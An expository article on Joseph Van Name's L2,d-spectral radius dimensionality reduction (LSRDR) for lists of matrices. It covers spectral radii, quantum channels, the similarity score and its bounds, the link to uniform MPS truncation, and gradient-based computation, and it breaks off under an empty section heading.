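# Joseph Van Name's L2,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction (LSRDR)

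## Background: lists of matrices, spectral radii and quantum channels

An L2,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction, or LSRDR, replaces a list of r large n×n matrices A_1, …, A_r with a list of smaller d×d matrices X_1, …, X_r that should behave as much like the original list as possible. Each matrix transforms vectors, and the matrices in a list can be applied one after another in any order. Two lists behave alike if applying their matrices in the same sequence (the first, then the third, then the first again) has related effects in both. Shrinking each A_j separately would lose those relations. The method instead scores each candidate list by a ratio of spectral radii, and an LSRDR is a list whose score no slight change can improve.

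The method comes from Joseph Van Name. In July 2023 he introduced himself on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI safety, as a PhD mathematician and the creator of a cryptocurrency. Earlier works under the same name, presumably his, are in pure mathematics. *Boolean Partition Algebras* (Van Name, 2013) is about a kind of Boolean algebra, and *Generalizations of Laver tables* (Van Name, 2018) is about algebraic structures that arise in set theory. The cryptocurrency, Circcash (2020), is a fork of Bitcoin. Its mining puzzle, Hashspin, is meant to speed up the development of reversible computing hardware, which uses circuits whose steps can run backwards.

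Van Name had to construct a cryptographic algorithm for this puzzle, and he devised LSRDR to evaluate the security of block ciphers. A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble fixed-length blocks of bits. Each key permutes the possible blocks, and a permutation can be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s, so a cipher gives a list of very large matrices, one for each key. In 2023 Van Name had not finished analysing Circcash itself because he lacked the computing power to reduce matrices with 2³² − 1 rows. By then he saw more promise in machine learning. He hoped that LSRDRs would help people interpret existing models and build more interpretable ones, though he did not expect them to replace neural networks.

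There seems to be no paper on LSRDR and no public code for it. Van Name has described the work in posts and comments on LessWrong and in a few YouTube videos that animate the optimization. He gives most of the definitions alongside his experiments in *Joseph Van Name's Shortform*, a running page of notes. The formulas are explicit enough for anyone with a linear algebra library to implement the method, but readers have to rely on his own reports for the experimental results. He usually says which statements he has proved and which he has only observed on a computer.

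### Spectral radius, tensor product and joint similarity

An eigenvalue of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. The spectral radius ρ(M) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, complex ones included. Take the matrix M with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so ρ(M) = 2, even though M stretches some vectors fourfold. The fourfold stretching does not last. M² is 4 times the identity matrix, so two steps together multiply every vector by 4, which averages out at a factor of 2 per step. A second, equivalent definition captures this long-run rate:

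ρ(M) = lim ‖Mᵐ‖^(1/m) as m → ∞,

where ‖Mᵐ‖ is the largest factor by which Mᵐ stretches any vector. For the example, the values at m = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are 4, 2, 2.52, 2 and 2.30, and they close in on 2. Other ways of measuring the size of Mᵐ give the same limit, as Van Name points out.

The tensor product A⊗B, also known as the Kronecker product, is the block matrix that results from replacing each entry a of A with the block aB. If A has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), and B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), then A⊗B is

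```
0 1 0 2
1 0 2 0
0 0 0 3
0 0 3 0
```

The tensor product u⊗v of two vectors lists all products of an entry of u with an entry of v, or equivalently arranges them in the matrix uvᵀ. The preliminaries of *A Logspace-Constructive Proof of L=SL* (2025), a paper in complexity theory, include the rule that A⊗B sends u⊗v to Au⊗Bv. The eigenvalues of A⊗B are therefore the products of an eigenvalue of A with an eigenvalue of B. In the example, A has eigenvalues 1 and 3, B has 1 and −1, and A⊗B has 1, −1, 3 and −3.

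For a single pair of matrices, ρ(A⊗B) = ρ(A)ρ(B). The spectral radius of a sum of tensor products depends on more than the eigenvalues of the individual matrices. Let E have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let F have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). E and F have the same eigenvalues, all zero. Yet E⊗E + F⊗F, which pairs the list (E, F) with itself, has spectral radius 1, while E⊗E + F⊗E, which pairs (E, F) with (E, E), has spectral radius 0. LSRDR relies on the spectral radius of such sums being sensitive to how the matrices in a list relate to each other.

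Two lists of matrices are jointly similar if they differ only by a change of coordinates, meaning that a single invertible matrix C turns each A_j in the first list into C A_j C⁻¹ in the second. For example, suppose D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, and E is the 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then (D, E) and (D, 2E) are jointly similar, by taking C diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Joint similarity is stricter than similarity of each pair of corresponding matrices, because the same C must work for the whole list. If D′ is the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1, then D and D′ are similar, since swapping the two coordinates turns one into the other. But (D, D) and (D, D′) are not jointly similar, since no C can turn two equal matrices into two different ones.

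Replacing every X_j with C X_j C⁻¹ conjugates the sum A_1⊗X_1 + … + A_r⊗X_r by I⊗C, so its spectral radius does not change. Any method that scores lists by such spectral radii can therefore determine its answer only up to joint similarity.

### The operators Γ and Φ

Van Name states the method in two forms, one with tensor products and one with an operator acting on matrices. The second form uses the conjugate transpose X*, which flips X over its diagonal and replaces each entry with its complex conjugate. If X has rows (1, i) and (0, 2), then X* has rows (1, 0) and (−i, 2). The matrix conj(X) is conjugated but not flipped, so its rows are (1, −i) and (0, 2). For real matrices, X* is the ordinary transpose and conj(X) is X itself.

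Given a list A of n×n matrices and a list X of d×d matrices, the operator Γ(A;X) takes an n×d matrix U and returns another:

Γ(A;X)(U) = A_1 U X_1* + … + A_r U X_r*.

When both lists are the same, Φ(A) denotes the operator Γ(A;A), which sends an n×n matrix U to the sum of A_j U A_j* over all j.

Applying Γ(A;X) twice gives the sum of all terms (A_k A_j) U (X_k X_j)*, and applying it m times gives one term for every sequence of m indices. Each term has a product of the large matrices on one side of U and the corresponding product of the small matrices on the other. The spectral radius of Γ(A;X) is the growth rate of this sum, so it reflects how similarly the two lists behave when their matrices are multiplied in the same order. When d = 1, each X_j is a single number x_j, U is a column vector, and Γ(A;X) is multiplication by the weighted sum of the matrices A_j with weights conj(x_j).

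The operator form and the tensor form agree, and writing out the columns of U shows why. Call these columns u_1, …, u_d, and let x_kl be the entry of X_j in row k and column l. Column k of A_j U X_j* is then the sum over l of conj(x_kl) A_j u_l. Now stack the columns of U into one long vector with nd entries. The map from U to A_j U X_j* becomes a large matrix whose block in position (k, l) is conj(x_kl) A_j, and this matrix is conj(X_j)⊗A_j. Listing the nd entries in a different order, row by row instead of column by column, turns it into A_j⊗conj(X_j). The same reordering works for every j, and reordering coordinates does not affect eigenvalues. So Γ(A;X) has the same eigenvalues as

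A_1⊗conj(X_1) + … + A_r⊗conj(X_r).

The formula that Van Name gave in July 2023 has no conjugates, but he stated it for real matrices, where they make no difference.

With the operator form, a program never has to write out the sum of tensor products as a matrix. For n = 1000 and d = 10, that matrix would have 100 million entries, whereas Γ(A;X) acts on matrices U with only 10,000 entries. The operator form also works for quaternions, and Van Name uses it with them. Quaternions are a four-dimensional number system in which the order of multiplication matters.

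### Completely positive operators and quantum channels

A matrix is positive semidefinite if it has the form VV* for some V, or equivalently, if it equals its own conjugate transpose and has no negative eigenvalues. These matrices are analogous to non-negative numbers. An operator is positive if it sends positive semidefinite matrices to positive semidefinite matrices. Φ(A) is positive because, if U = VV*, each term A_j U A_j* = (A_j V)(A_j V)* is positive semidefinite, and so is the sum of these terms. Γ(A;X) is generally not positive when its two lists differ.

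Complete positivity is a stronger condition. Under the mathematician Man-Duen Choi's definition, which *A tale of two complete positivities* states using Kronecker products, an operator is completely positive if, for every p, applying it to each block of a positive semidefinite matrix divided into a p×p grid of blocks gives another positive semidefinite matrix. Transposition is positive but not completely positive. The 4×4 matrix with rows (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) is positive semidefinite, but transposing each of its four 2×2 blocks produces a matrix with the eigenvalue −1. Every Φ(A) is completely positive, by the same calculation as for plain positivity. Choi proved the converse for complex matrices, that every completely positive operator has the form U ↦ A_1 U A_1* + … + A_r U A_r*. Van Name uses this formula as the definition. The smallest possible r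 is the operator's Choi rank.

These operators are standard in quantum information theory, for which Van Name refers readers to John Watrous's textbook *The Theory of Quantum Information*. A positive semidefinite matrix with trace 1 describes the state of a quantum system. A quantum channel is a completely positive operator that preserves the trace, so it sends states to states. Complete positivity is needed because the system may be entangled with a second system that the channel does not act on, and the joint state must remain valid. The matrices A_j in the formula are the channel's Kraus matrices. The trace of Φ(A)(U) equals the trace of (A_1*A_1 + … + A_r*A_r)U, so Φ(A) preserves the trace exactly when A_1*A_1 + … + A_r*A_r is the identity matrix.

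The completely depolarizing channel on one qubit, the smallest quantum system, makes a good example. Its Kraus matrices are I, X, Y and Z, each divided by 2. Here I is the 2×2 identity and the other three are the Pauli matrices: X has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), Y has rows (0, −i) and (i, 0), and Z has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Let U have rows (p, q) and (s, t). The four terms, before division by 4, are

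- I U I*, with rows (p, q) and (s, t);
- X U X*, with rows (t, s) and (q, p);
- Y U Y*, with rows (t, −s) and (−q, p);
- Z U Z*, with rows (p, −q) and (−s, t).

The off-diagonal entries cancel and each diagonal entry sums to 2(p + t). Dividing by 4 gives (p + t)/2 times the identity. Every state has p + t = 1, so the channel sends every state to I/2, the completely mixed state, and erases all information about its input. As an operator on 2×2 matrices, the channel has eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0.

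The tensor form gives the same result. Dividing I⊗I + X⊗conj(X) + Y⊗conj(Y) + Z⊗conj(Z) by 4 gives the matrix with rows (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), whose eigenvalues are again 1, 0, 0 and 0. Without the conjugates, the Y term changes sign and the spectral radius drops from 1 to 1/2.

Different lists of Kraus matrices can give the same channel. The depolarizing channel, for instance, also arises from the four matrices that have a single entry 1/√2 and zeros elsewhere. If two Kraus lists give the same channel and are padded with zeros to equal length, each matrix in one list is a combination of the matrices in the other, with coefficients from a unitary matrix. Mixing A_1, …, A_r and X_1, …, X_r with the same coefficients leaves Γ(A;X) unchanged, because the coefficients cancel in the sum. An LSRDR of one Kraus list therefore converts into an LSRDR of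 any other list for the channel, so one can speak of reducing the channel itself.

### The Perron-Frobenius fact

For a square matrix with non-negative entries, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that the spectral radius is itself an eigenvalue and has an eigenvector with no negative entries. Completely positive operators obey the same rule, with positive semidefinite matrices in place of non-negative vectors: some non-zero positive semidefinite H satisfies Φ(A)(H) = ρ(Φ(A))H. To see why, write Φ for Φ(A), pick a number t slightly larger than ρ(Φ), and form the sum

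R_t = I/t + Φ(I)/t² + Φ(Φ(I))/t³ + …

Every term is positive semidefinite, and applying Φ to the sum gives Φ(R_t) = tR_t − I. As t falls towards ρ(Φ), R_t grows without bound. If we rescale R_t to trace 1, the −I term tends to 0, and in the limit we get a positive semidefinite H with Φ(H) = ρ(Φ)H. If Φ is a quantum channel, taking traces of both sides gives ρ(Φ) = 1, so H is a state that the channel leaves unchanged. For the depolarizing channel, H is I/2.

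LSRDR uses the square root of ρ(Φ(A)) as a length for the list A. Taking the square root makes this length equal ρ(A) when the list is a single matrix. Van Name calls it the L2-spectral radius, but others have also studied it. Pascoe (2021), in *The outer spectral radius and dynamics of completely positive maps*, studied it as a special case of Blondel and Nesterov's approximation to the joint spectral radius. The joint spectral radius is the fastest growth rate that products of matrices from a list can reach.

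The Perron-Frobenius fact also connects general lists of matrices to quantum channels. The operator that sends U to A_1*UA_1 + … + A_r*UA_r is completely positive too, and it has the same spectral radius as Φ(A), so it has a positive semidefinite eigenvector G with that eigenvalue. If sums and products of the A_j yield every n×n complex matrix, then G is invertible. In that case, let B be the positive square root of G and let λ = 1/√ρ(Φ(A)). The matrices λBA_jB⁻¹ satisfy the trace condition for Kraus matrices, as one can check by substituting B² = G. Every such list is therefore a Kraus list of some quantum channel, up to joint similarity and a constant factor. Van Name concludes that one should regard LSRDRs as dimensionality reductions of quantum channels.

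Channels also help establish whether a best reduction exists. In *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, Van Name treats a relative of LSRDR that starts from a polynomial in several matrices, and he remarks that quantum channels are needed to prove that its score attains a maximum. The likely reason is that joint similarity can make the entries of a list arbitrarily large without changing any spectral radius, as when it turns (D, E) into (D, 1000E), so the entries could grow without bound in a search over all lists. Channels of a given size form a closed and bounded set, on which every continuous function attains its maximum.

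## The fitness function: a similarity score for lists of matrices

To reduce a list A of r matrices of size n×n, Van Name fixes a smaller size d and gives every list X of r matrices of size d×d the fitness

F(X) = ρ(A_1⊗conj(X_1) + … + A_r⊗conj(X_r)) / ρ(X_1⊗conj(X_1) + … + X_r⊗conj(X_r))^(1/2).

An LSRDR of A is a list X at which F has a local maximum. Van Name (2023) gave this formula for real matrices when he introduced himself on LessWrong.

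The numerator, ρ(Γ(A;X)), is large when products of the A_j tend to agree with products of the X_j in the same order. The denominator, ρ2(X), is the length of the list X. Without it, doubling every X_j would double the fitness, so a search could increase F forever just by scaling X. Dividing by the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, would also prevent this, but that length depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a joint similarity can change (D, E) into (D, 1000E), which has a much larger ordinary length. Joint similarity changes neither the numerator nor ρ2. F is undefined when ρ2(X) = 0, as it is for the list (E, E).

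### From fitness to similarity

The length ρ2(A) does not depend on X. Dividing F by it therefore rescales the fitness without moving any maximum, and gives the L2-spectral radius similarity,

s(A, X) = ρ(Γ(A;X)) / (ρ2(A) ρ2(X)).

When n = d = 1, the lists are two vectors a and x with r entries each, and the score is |a_1 conj(x_1) + … + a_r conj(x_r)| divided by the product of their lengths, which is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. When r = 1, each list holds a single matrix and ρ(A⊗conj(X)) = ρ(A)ρ(X), so the score is 1 whenever it is defined. The method is therefore only useful for lists of two or more matrices, because the score depends on how the matrices in a list relate to one another.

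### Why the score is at most 1

Like the cosine, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the proof rests on the same Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Call a sequence w = (j_1, …, j_m) of indices a word of length m, and write A_w for the product A_{j_1}…A_{j_m}. Applying Γ(A;X) m times sends U to the sum of A_w U X_w* over all r^m words. The operator that sends U to BUC* has the trace Tr(B) conj(Tr(C)), so

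Tr Γ(A;X)ᵐ = sum over words w of Tr(A_w) conj(Tr(X_w)).

The right-hand side is an inner product of two vectors with r^m entries, one holding the traces of all the A-words and the other those of all the X-words. When the two lists are equal, the formula becomes Tr Φ(A)ᵐ = sum of |Tr(A_w)|², an identity that Van Name gives in *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

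|Tr Γ(A;X)ᵐ|² ≤ Tr Φ(A)ᵐ · Tr Φ(X)ᵐ.

Φ(A) has n² eigenvalues, none larger in absolute value than ρ2(A)², so Tr Φ(A)ᵐ is at most n²ρ2(A)^(2m). The same bound holds for X with d in place of n. Taking square roots gives

|Tr Γ(A;X)ᵐ| ≤ nd (ρ2(A)ρ2(X))ᵐ.

When we take m-th roots and let m grow, the factor (nd)^(1/m) tends to 1. On the left, the m-th powers of the eigenvalues can cancel for some m, as those of 2 and −2 do whenever m is odd, but there are arbitrarily large m for which the m-th root is as close as we like to ρ(Γ(A;X)). So ρ(Γ(A;X)) ≤ ρ2(A)ρ2(X), and the score is at most 1.

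The proof also gives the score a concrete meaning. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors of traces typically shrinks like s(A, X)ᵐ as m grows, so the score is roughly the factor by which the cosine shrinks with each additional multiplication. For words of length 100, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.37, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.00003.

### What the score ignores

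Multiplying every X_j by the same non-zero number λ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by |λ|, and joint similarity changes neither. The lists X_j and λCX_jC⁻¹ therefore have the same score against A, and any list with ρ2 > 0 has score 1 against any copy of itself changed in this way. Van Name uses this to compare two sets of data points, x_1, …, x_r and y_1, …, y_r. He first normalizes each set to have mean zero and identity covariance, then scores the list of matrices x_j x_j* against y_j y_j*. If a rotation, or any other affine map, relates the original sets, the score is 1, even if the map is unknown.

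Van Name states a theorem that the converse holds when n = d and each list generates the full algebra of n×n complex matrices, meaning that sums and products of its members yield every such matrix. In that case, the score is 1 only if A_j = λCX_jC⁻¹ for some λ and C.

Lists that do not generate the full algebra can reach a score of 1 while differing in substance, as a small example shows. Let A_1 be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0, let A_2 be the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1, and take d = 1. X is then a pair of numbers (x_1, x_2). The weighted sum conj(x_1)A_1 + conj(x_2)A_2 is diagonal with entries 2conj(x_1) and conj(x_2), so

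F(X) = max(2|x_1|, |x_2|) / √(|x_1|² + |x_2|²).

Since F doesn't depend on the phases of the two numbers or on their common scale, we can write |x_1| = cos θ and |x_2| = sin θ, with θ between 0° and 90°. The fitness is 2 at θ = 0°, falls to 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 at about 63°, where 2cos θ = sin θ, and then rises to 1 at 90°. The local maxima are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1). Φ(A) has eigenvalues 4, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ2(A) = 2 and the similarity scores at these maxima are 1 and 1/2.

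This input has two different LSRDRs, one with half the fitness of the other, and which one a search finds depends on where it starts. A search that starts in a random direction and always moves uphill in small steps reaches the better maximum about 70% of the time with real numbers and 80% with complex numbers. F therefore doesn't always have a unique local maximum, though it may on typical inputs.

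The reduction (1, 0) gets a perfect score even though it discards A_2 entirely. Among words of length m, A_1 repeated m times has trace 2^m, A_2 repeated m times has trace 1, and every mixed word has trace 0. For large m, the first trace is so much larger than the second that the score does not reflect the loss of A_2. A high score therefore means that X reproduces the fastest-growing part of A, which may be only a fraction of A's behavior.

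For the same reason, similarity is not transitive. For lists A and B, let A⊕B be the list of block-diagonal matrices with A_j in one block and B_j in the other. Van Name points out that A and B can each have score 1 against A⊕B, whatever their score against each other. For instance, the one-dimensional lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have score 0 against each other, but each has score 1 against the list of diagonal matrices that combines them. His statement needs the condition that A and B have equal length ρ2, which rescaling can arrange. Without it, the shorter list can score below 1. If (2, 0) replaces (1, 0) in the example, it still scores 1 against the new combined list, but (0, 1) scores only 1/2.

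### Scores for random matrices

To judge whether a score is high, one needs to know what unrelated or damaged lists would get. Van Name measured this on a computer with random real matrices:

- If X_j is the upper left m×m corner of A_j, the score is about √(m/n).
- If X_j is A_j with each entry independently kept with probability α and otherwise set to 0, the score is about √α.
- If A and X are independent lists of matrices with standard Gaussian entries, the score is about 1/√r and varies little from one trial to the next.

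A corner contains m² of the n² entries in each matrix, so we set α = m²/n² for a fair comparison. The scattered entries then score m/n, and the corner scores √(m/n). If both keep a quarter of the entries, the corner scores about 0.71 and the scattered entries 0.5. If both keep 1%, the scores are 0.32 and 0.1. Van Name concludes that the corner captures the behaviour of the original matrices more efficiently. The ordinary cosine doesn't distinguish the two, because if we write out each list as one long vector, with zeros for the missing entries, both ways of keeping a quarter of the entries give a cosine of about 0.5.

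A rough calculation reproduces the figure for corners. Suppose the entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over the random choices, Φ(A) sends U to r·Tr(U) times the identity. The identity is an eigenvector with eigenvalue rn, so ρ2(A) ≈ √(rn). Likewise, ρ2(X) ≈ √(rm) for the corner. The m×m identity above a block of zeros is an eigenvector of the average of Γ(A;X), with eigenvalue rm, so the score is about rm/√(rn·rm) = √(m/n). With scattered entries, the same reasoning gives √α.

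For independent lists, the average of Γ(A;X) is zero, so the score of 1/√r comes only from random fluctuations. These fluctuations also set a rough minimum for the other cases, so one can expect a score of √(m/n) only when that value is well above 1/√r. Unrelated lists score about 0.1 with 100 matrices and about 0.5 with four, so a score of 0.5 would be notable only for the longer lists.

### Reducing a quantum channel

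The invariances let us treat LSRDR as a problem about quantum channels. If A generates the full matrix algebra, a rescaling and a joint similarity convert it into the Kraus list of a channel, as the background explained, without affecting any score. The same conversion applies to X whenever X generates all d×d matrices, as almost every list of two or more matrices does. Channels have ρ2 = 1, so both lengths drop out of the score. The problem is then to find a Kraus list of a channel on a d-dimensional system that maximizes ρ(Γ(A;X)). A maximizer exists because the Kraus lists of a given size form a closed and bounded set. No other list scores higher, because lists that fail to generate the full algebra are limits of lists that do. F therefore always attains a global maximum, although a search may stop at a lower local maximum.

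The best score is the same for every Kraus list of a given channel, because a reduction of one list converts into a reduction of any other. For example, the completely depolarizing channel on one qubit has a Kraus list of four matrices, each with a single nonzero entry, 1/√2. Reducing this list to d = 1 means choosing four numbers x_j. Their conjugates fill a 2×2 matrix M, and the score is ρ(M)/√2 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared absolute entries of M. The maximum is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is reached exactly when M is a nonzero multiple of an orthogonal projection onto a line. The Kraus list made from the Pauli matrices has the same best score, attained with weights (1, 0, 0, 1) on I, X, Y and Z. Because of the channel's symmetry, every line gives an equally good reduction, so the LSRDR is not unique, even up to rescaling.

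Channels also provide a short proof of Van Name's theorem on scores of 1. Let A and X be Kraus lists of channels, let A generate the full algebra, and suppose their score is 1. The adjoint of Γ(A;X) then has an eigenvector V, an n×d matrix with

A_1*VX_1 + … + A_r*VX_r = μV and |μ| = 1.

We can scale V so that it lengthens no vector but preserves the length of some unit vector v. Since X is a Kraus list, the squared lengths of X_1v, …, X_rv add up to 1. Applying V to these vectors cannot increase their total squared length, and combining the results with the matrices A_j* cannot increase it either. The result, μVv, has length 1, so both steps preserve the total squared length. Therefore V preserves the length of each X_jv, and VX_jv = μA_jVv. It follows that the vectors whose length V preserves form a subspace that every X_j maps into itself, and V maps this subspace onto one that every A_j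 maps into itself. Since A generates all n×n matrices, the only nonzero subspace that every A_j maps into itself is the whole n-dimensional space.

If d = n, then V is unitary and A_j = μ⁻¹VX_jV⁻¹, as the theorem states. If d < n, V cannot map onto the whole space, so every reduction of a generating list to smaller matrices scores strictly less than 1.

### Earlier mathematics and physics

The denominator of F is Pascoe's outer spectral radius, although his formula writes the tensor factors in a different order. Pascoe also shows how to convert a generating list into a channel. He studies one list at a time, so his outer spectral radius gives the lengths in the score but not the numerator, which compares two lists.

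Two results help explain why ρ2 is a sensible length. Gelu Popescu proved that ρ2(X) is the smallest value that the norm of the wide matrix [SX_1S⁻¹ … SX_rS⁻¹] can reach or approach as S ranges over all invertible matrices, and Pascoe gives an elementary proof. In other words, ρ2 is the length of a list in the coordinates that make it shortest. Pascoe also shows that the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth rate of any sequence of products, lies between ρ2(X)/√r and ρ2(X). The lower bound is attained by r copies of the identity matrix, for which the joint spectral radius is 1 and ρ2 is √r. *Spectral radii for subsets of Hilbert C*-modules* (2024) extends the outer spectral radius to infinite-dimensional settings, where the spectral radius of a positive operator need not be an eigenvalue.

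The whole fitness function appears in physics. A uniform matrix product state uses a list of r matrices to describe a long chain of identical quantum particles, each with r basis states. On a closed chain of N particles, the coefficient of the configuration w = (j_1, …, j_N) is Tr(A_w), so the state is the vector of traces from the proof above. Physicists call the matrix size n the bond dimension. Simulations with large bond dimensions take a lot of computation, so physicists look for smaller matrices that give nearly the same state.

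Vanhecke, Van Damme and colleagues (2020), in *Tangent-space methods for truncating uniform MPS*, choose the smaller matrices to maximize the fidelity, which is the squared overlap of the two states divided by the squared length of the new one. The overlap on a chain of N particles is Tr Γ(A;X)ᴺ. It shrinks or grows exponentially with N, so they replace it with its N-th root in the limit of a long chain, which is the largest eigenvalue of what they call the mixed transfer matrix. That matrix is Γ(A;X) in tensor form. In Van Name's notation, they maximize

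log(ρ(Γ(A;X))² / ρ(Φ(X))) = 2 log F(X).

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the two problems have the same maxima. They also have the same invariances, since joint similarity is what physicists call gauge freedom, and rescaling is a change of phase and normalization. Vanhecke and colleagues assume that the matrices are injective, which excludes lists that split into independent blocks, like the diagonal example above. Van Name's definition does not require injectivity.

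In one of their examples, structured matrices score much higher than random ones would. They reduced a state of a chain of spin-4 particles from a total bond dimension of about 21,600 to about 700. The standard method of truncating each bond locally gave a fidelity per site, which by their definition is the similarity score, of 1 − 5.37×10⁻⁵. Maximizing the fidelity raised it to 1 − 3.78×10⁻⁵. For a random list, keeping a corner of the same relative size would score only about 0.18. The gain over local truncation is small per site, but over 10,000 sites it raises the overlap from about 0.58 to 0.69.

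The optimization behind LSRDR for complex matrices was therefore in print three years before Van Name posted his formula, and physicists still use it. *Variational Quantum Dimension Reduction for Recurrent Quantum Models* (2026) describes the same truncation, with the sum of tensor products written out. Van Name seems to have arrived at the optimization independently, through his work on block ciphers. His notes also contain a way of approximating tensors by products of matrices that amounts to a matrix product state with open ends. He writes that he has not seen this method elsewhere, though someone else may have found it. A LessWrong commenter later suggested papers on tensor networks, which include matrix product states, as possibly related work. Van Name also takes the score beyond the truncation problem of Vanhecke and colleagues by working with quaternions and by sometimes requiring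 the small matrices to be symmetric, antisymmetric or Hermitian (equal to their own conjugate transpose).

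## Computing a reduction: gradient ascent, the projection matrix and a gradient-free iteration

No general formula gives the maxima of F, so a program has to search for them. In *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices*, Van Name uses a variation of gradient ascent, which starts from random matrices X_j and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises F fastest. In 2025 he published a second algorithm that solves equations without gradients to find a projection matrix P, which describes the part of the original matrices that a reduction keeps.

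### Gradient ascent

The logarithm of F has the same maxima as F and is easier to differentiate:

log F(X) = log ρ(Γ(A;X)) − ½ log ρ(Φ(X)).

Both terms depend on X through an eigenvalue, so we need to know how an eigenvalue responds to a small change in its matrix. Let Mu = μu and v*M = μv*, which makes u a right eigenvector of M and v a left eigenvector. If M changes by dM, the first equation gives (dM)u + M du = (dμ)u + μ du. When we multiply by v* from the left, the terms with du cancel, and

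dμ = v*(dM)u / v*u.

The formula holds if μ is a simple eigenvalue, meaning that it is not a repeated root of the characteristic polynomial.

For Γ(A;X), the eigenvectors are n×d matrices U and V. They satisfy ΣA_jUX_j* = μU and ΣA_j*VX_j = conj(μ)V, where μ is the dominant eigenvalue, the one with the largest absolute value. For Φ(X), they are positive semidefinite d×d matrices K and L with ΣX_jKX_j* = νK and ΣX_j*LX_j = νL, where ν = ρ(Φ(X)). Substituting these into the formula gives the gradient of log F with respect to X_j:

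D_j = V*A_jU / (μ Tr(V*U)) − LX_jK / (ν Tr(LK)).

The first term is a compressed copy of A_j, and the second corrects for the change in the length of X. A basic version of the search goes as follows:

1. Fill the matrices X_j with random numbers.
2. Find U, V, K and L by power iteration. This means applying an operator to some starting matrix over and over, rescaling each time, until the dominant eigenvector outgrows everything else.
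3. Replace each X_j by X_j + ηD_j, where η is a small step size.
4. Divide every X_j by ρ2(X), which keeps the numbers in range without affecting F.
5. Return to step 2 with the latest eigenvectors as starting matrices, and stop when F no longer rises.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Computing A_jU takes n²d multiplications and multiplying the result by X_j* takes another nd², so one power step for Γ(A;X) takes rnd(n + d). For ten matrices with n = 1000 and d = 10, that is about 101 million multiplications, while a step for Φ(X) takes only 20,000. Since the X_j change little between updates, a few power steps each time are usually enough for an approximate gradient, and Van Name remarks that this takes less computation than it sounds. Block ciphers need even less, because multiplying by a permutation matrix only reorders the rows of U and so avoids the n²d multiplications.

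Power iteration slows down when the two largest eigenvalues are close in absolute value. If their ratio is 0.5, ten steps reduce the error about a thousandfold. If it is 0.999, the same reduction takes about 6,900 steps, and if the two have equal absolute values, the iteration generally does not converge. This always happens when the dominant eigenvalues of a real matrix are complex conjugates, and a program then has to track both.

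Ties can also put kinks in F, where the gradient jumps. In the diagonal example with two maxima, a kink lies at the bottom of the valley between them. Such kinks rarely stop an upward search, because where two simple eigenvalues switch order, F is the larger of two smooth functions and can have a local maximum only if both functions do.

### The projection matrix

Van Name observed that the trained matrices typically have the form

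X_j = λRA_jS,

where λ is a number, R is a d×n matrix, S is an n×d matrix, and P = SR satisfies P² = P. A matrix with this last property is a projection. The same R and S work for every j, so the whole reduction is a linear function of the A_j.

He presents this as an empirical observation, but we can derive it by setting the gradient to zero. Suppose that μ is simple and exceeds every other eigenvalue in absolute value, and that the X_j generate all d×d matrices, which makes K and L invertible. At a maximum D_j = 0, so LX_jK = cV*A_jU for some number c that is the same for every j, and therefore

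X_j = cL⁻¹V*A_jUK⁻¹.

This has the form RA_jS up to a constant. To see that SR is a projection, note that multiplying LX_jK = cV*A_jU by X_j* from the right and summing over j gives νLK = cμV*U. So V*U is a multiple of LK, and the product of L⁻¹V* and UK⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity. Rescaling these two matrices gives R and S with RS = I, so P = SR satisfies P² = S(RS)R = SR = P. In terms of the eigenvectors alone, P = U(V*U)⁻¹V*. The argument applies to every local maximum that meets the two conditions, however low its fitness.

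P leaves vectors in its d-dimensional image unchanged and sends vectors in its kernel, a complementary subspace, to zero. PA_jP therefore applies A_j only to the part of the input in the image of P, and keeps only the part of the output in that image. X_j is the same transformation written in d coordinates, up to the factor λ.

The image and kernel of P need not be at right angles. If we replace every A_j by CA_jC⁻¹, the same X remains an LSRDR because joint similarity does not affect F, but P becomes CPC⁻¹. In the diagonal example, the better maximum keeps the first coordinate, so P is diagonal with entries 1 and 0. If C has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the list becomes A_1 with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and A_2 with rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). The reduction (2, 0) now comes from R = (1, 1) and S = (1, 0)ᵀ, and P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its image is the horizontal axis, and its kernel is the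 line through (1, −1), at 45° to that axis. When all the A_j are symmetric and P is unique, P is symmetric, so the projection is orthogonal.

Two further matrices, G and H, determine P. H is the dominant eigenvector of Γ(A;PAP), where PAP is the list PA_1P, …, PA_rP, and G is the dominant eigenvector of the adjoint operator. Both have trace 1. Van Name observed that G and H are positive semidefinite, that H has the same image as P, and that the image of G is the orthogonal complement of P's kernel. This also follows from the derivation, because H is a multiple of UK⁻¹U* and G is a multiple of VL⁻¹V*. P is then the only matrix that fixes every vector in the image of H and maps every vector in the kernel of G to zero. In the slanted example, H has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and all four entries of G are 1/2.

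With E = Φ(A) and E* for its adjoint, the three matrices satisfy

P·E(H) = F(X)²·H and P*·E*(G) = F(X)²·G.

In the example, F(X) = 2 and E(H) = 4H. Van Name describes G and H as the dominant clusters of dimensions in the original list.

### When the small matrices do not determine P

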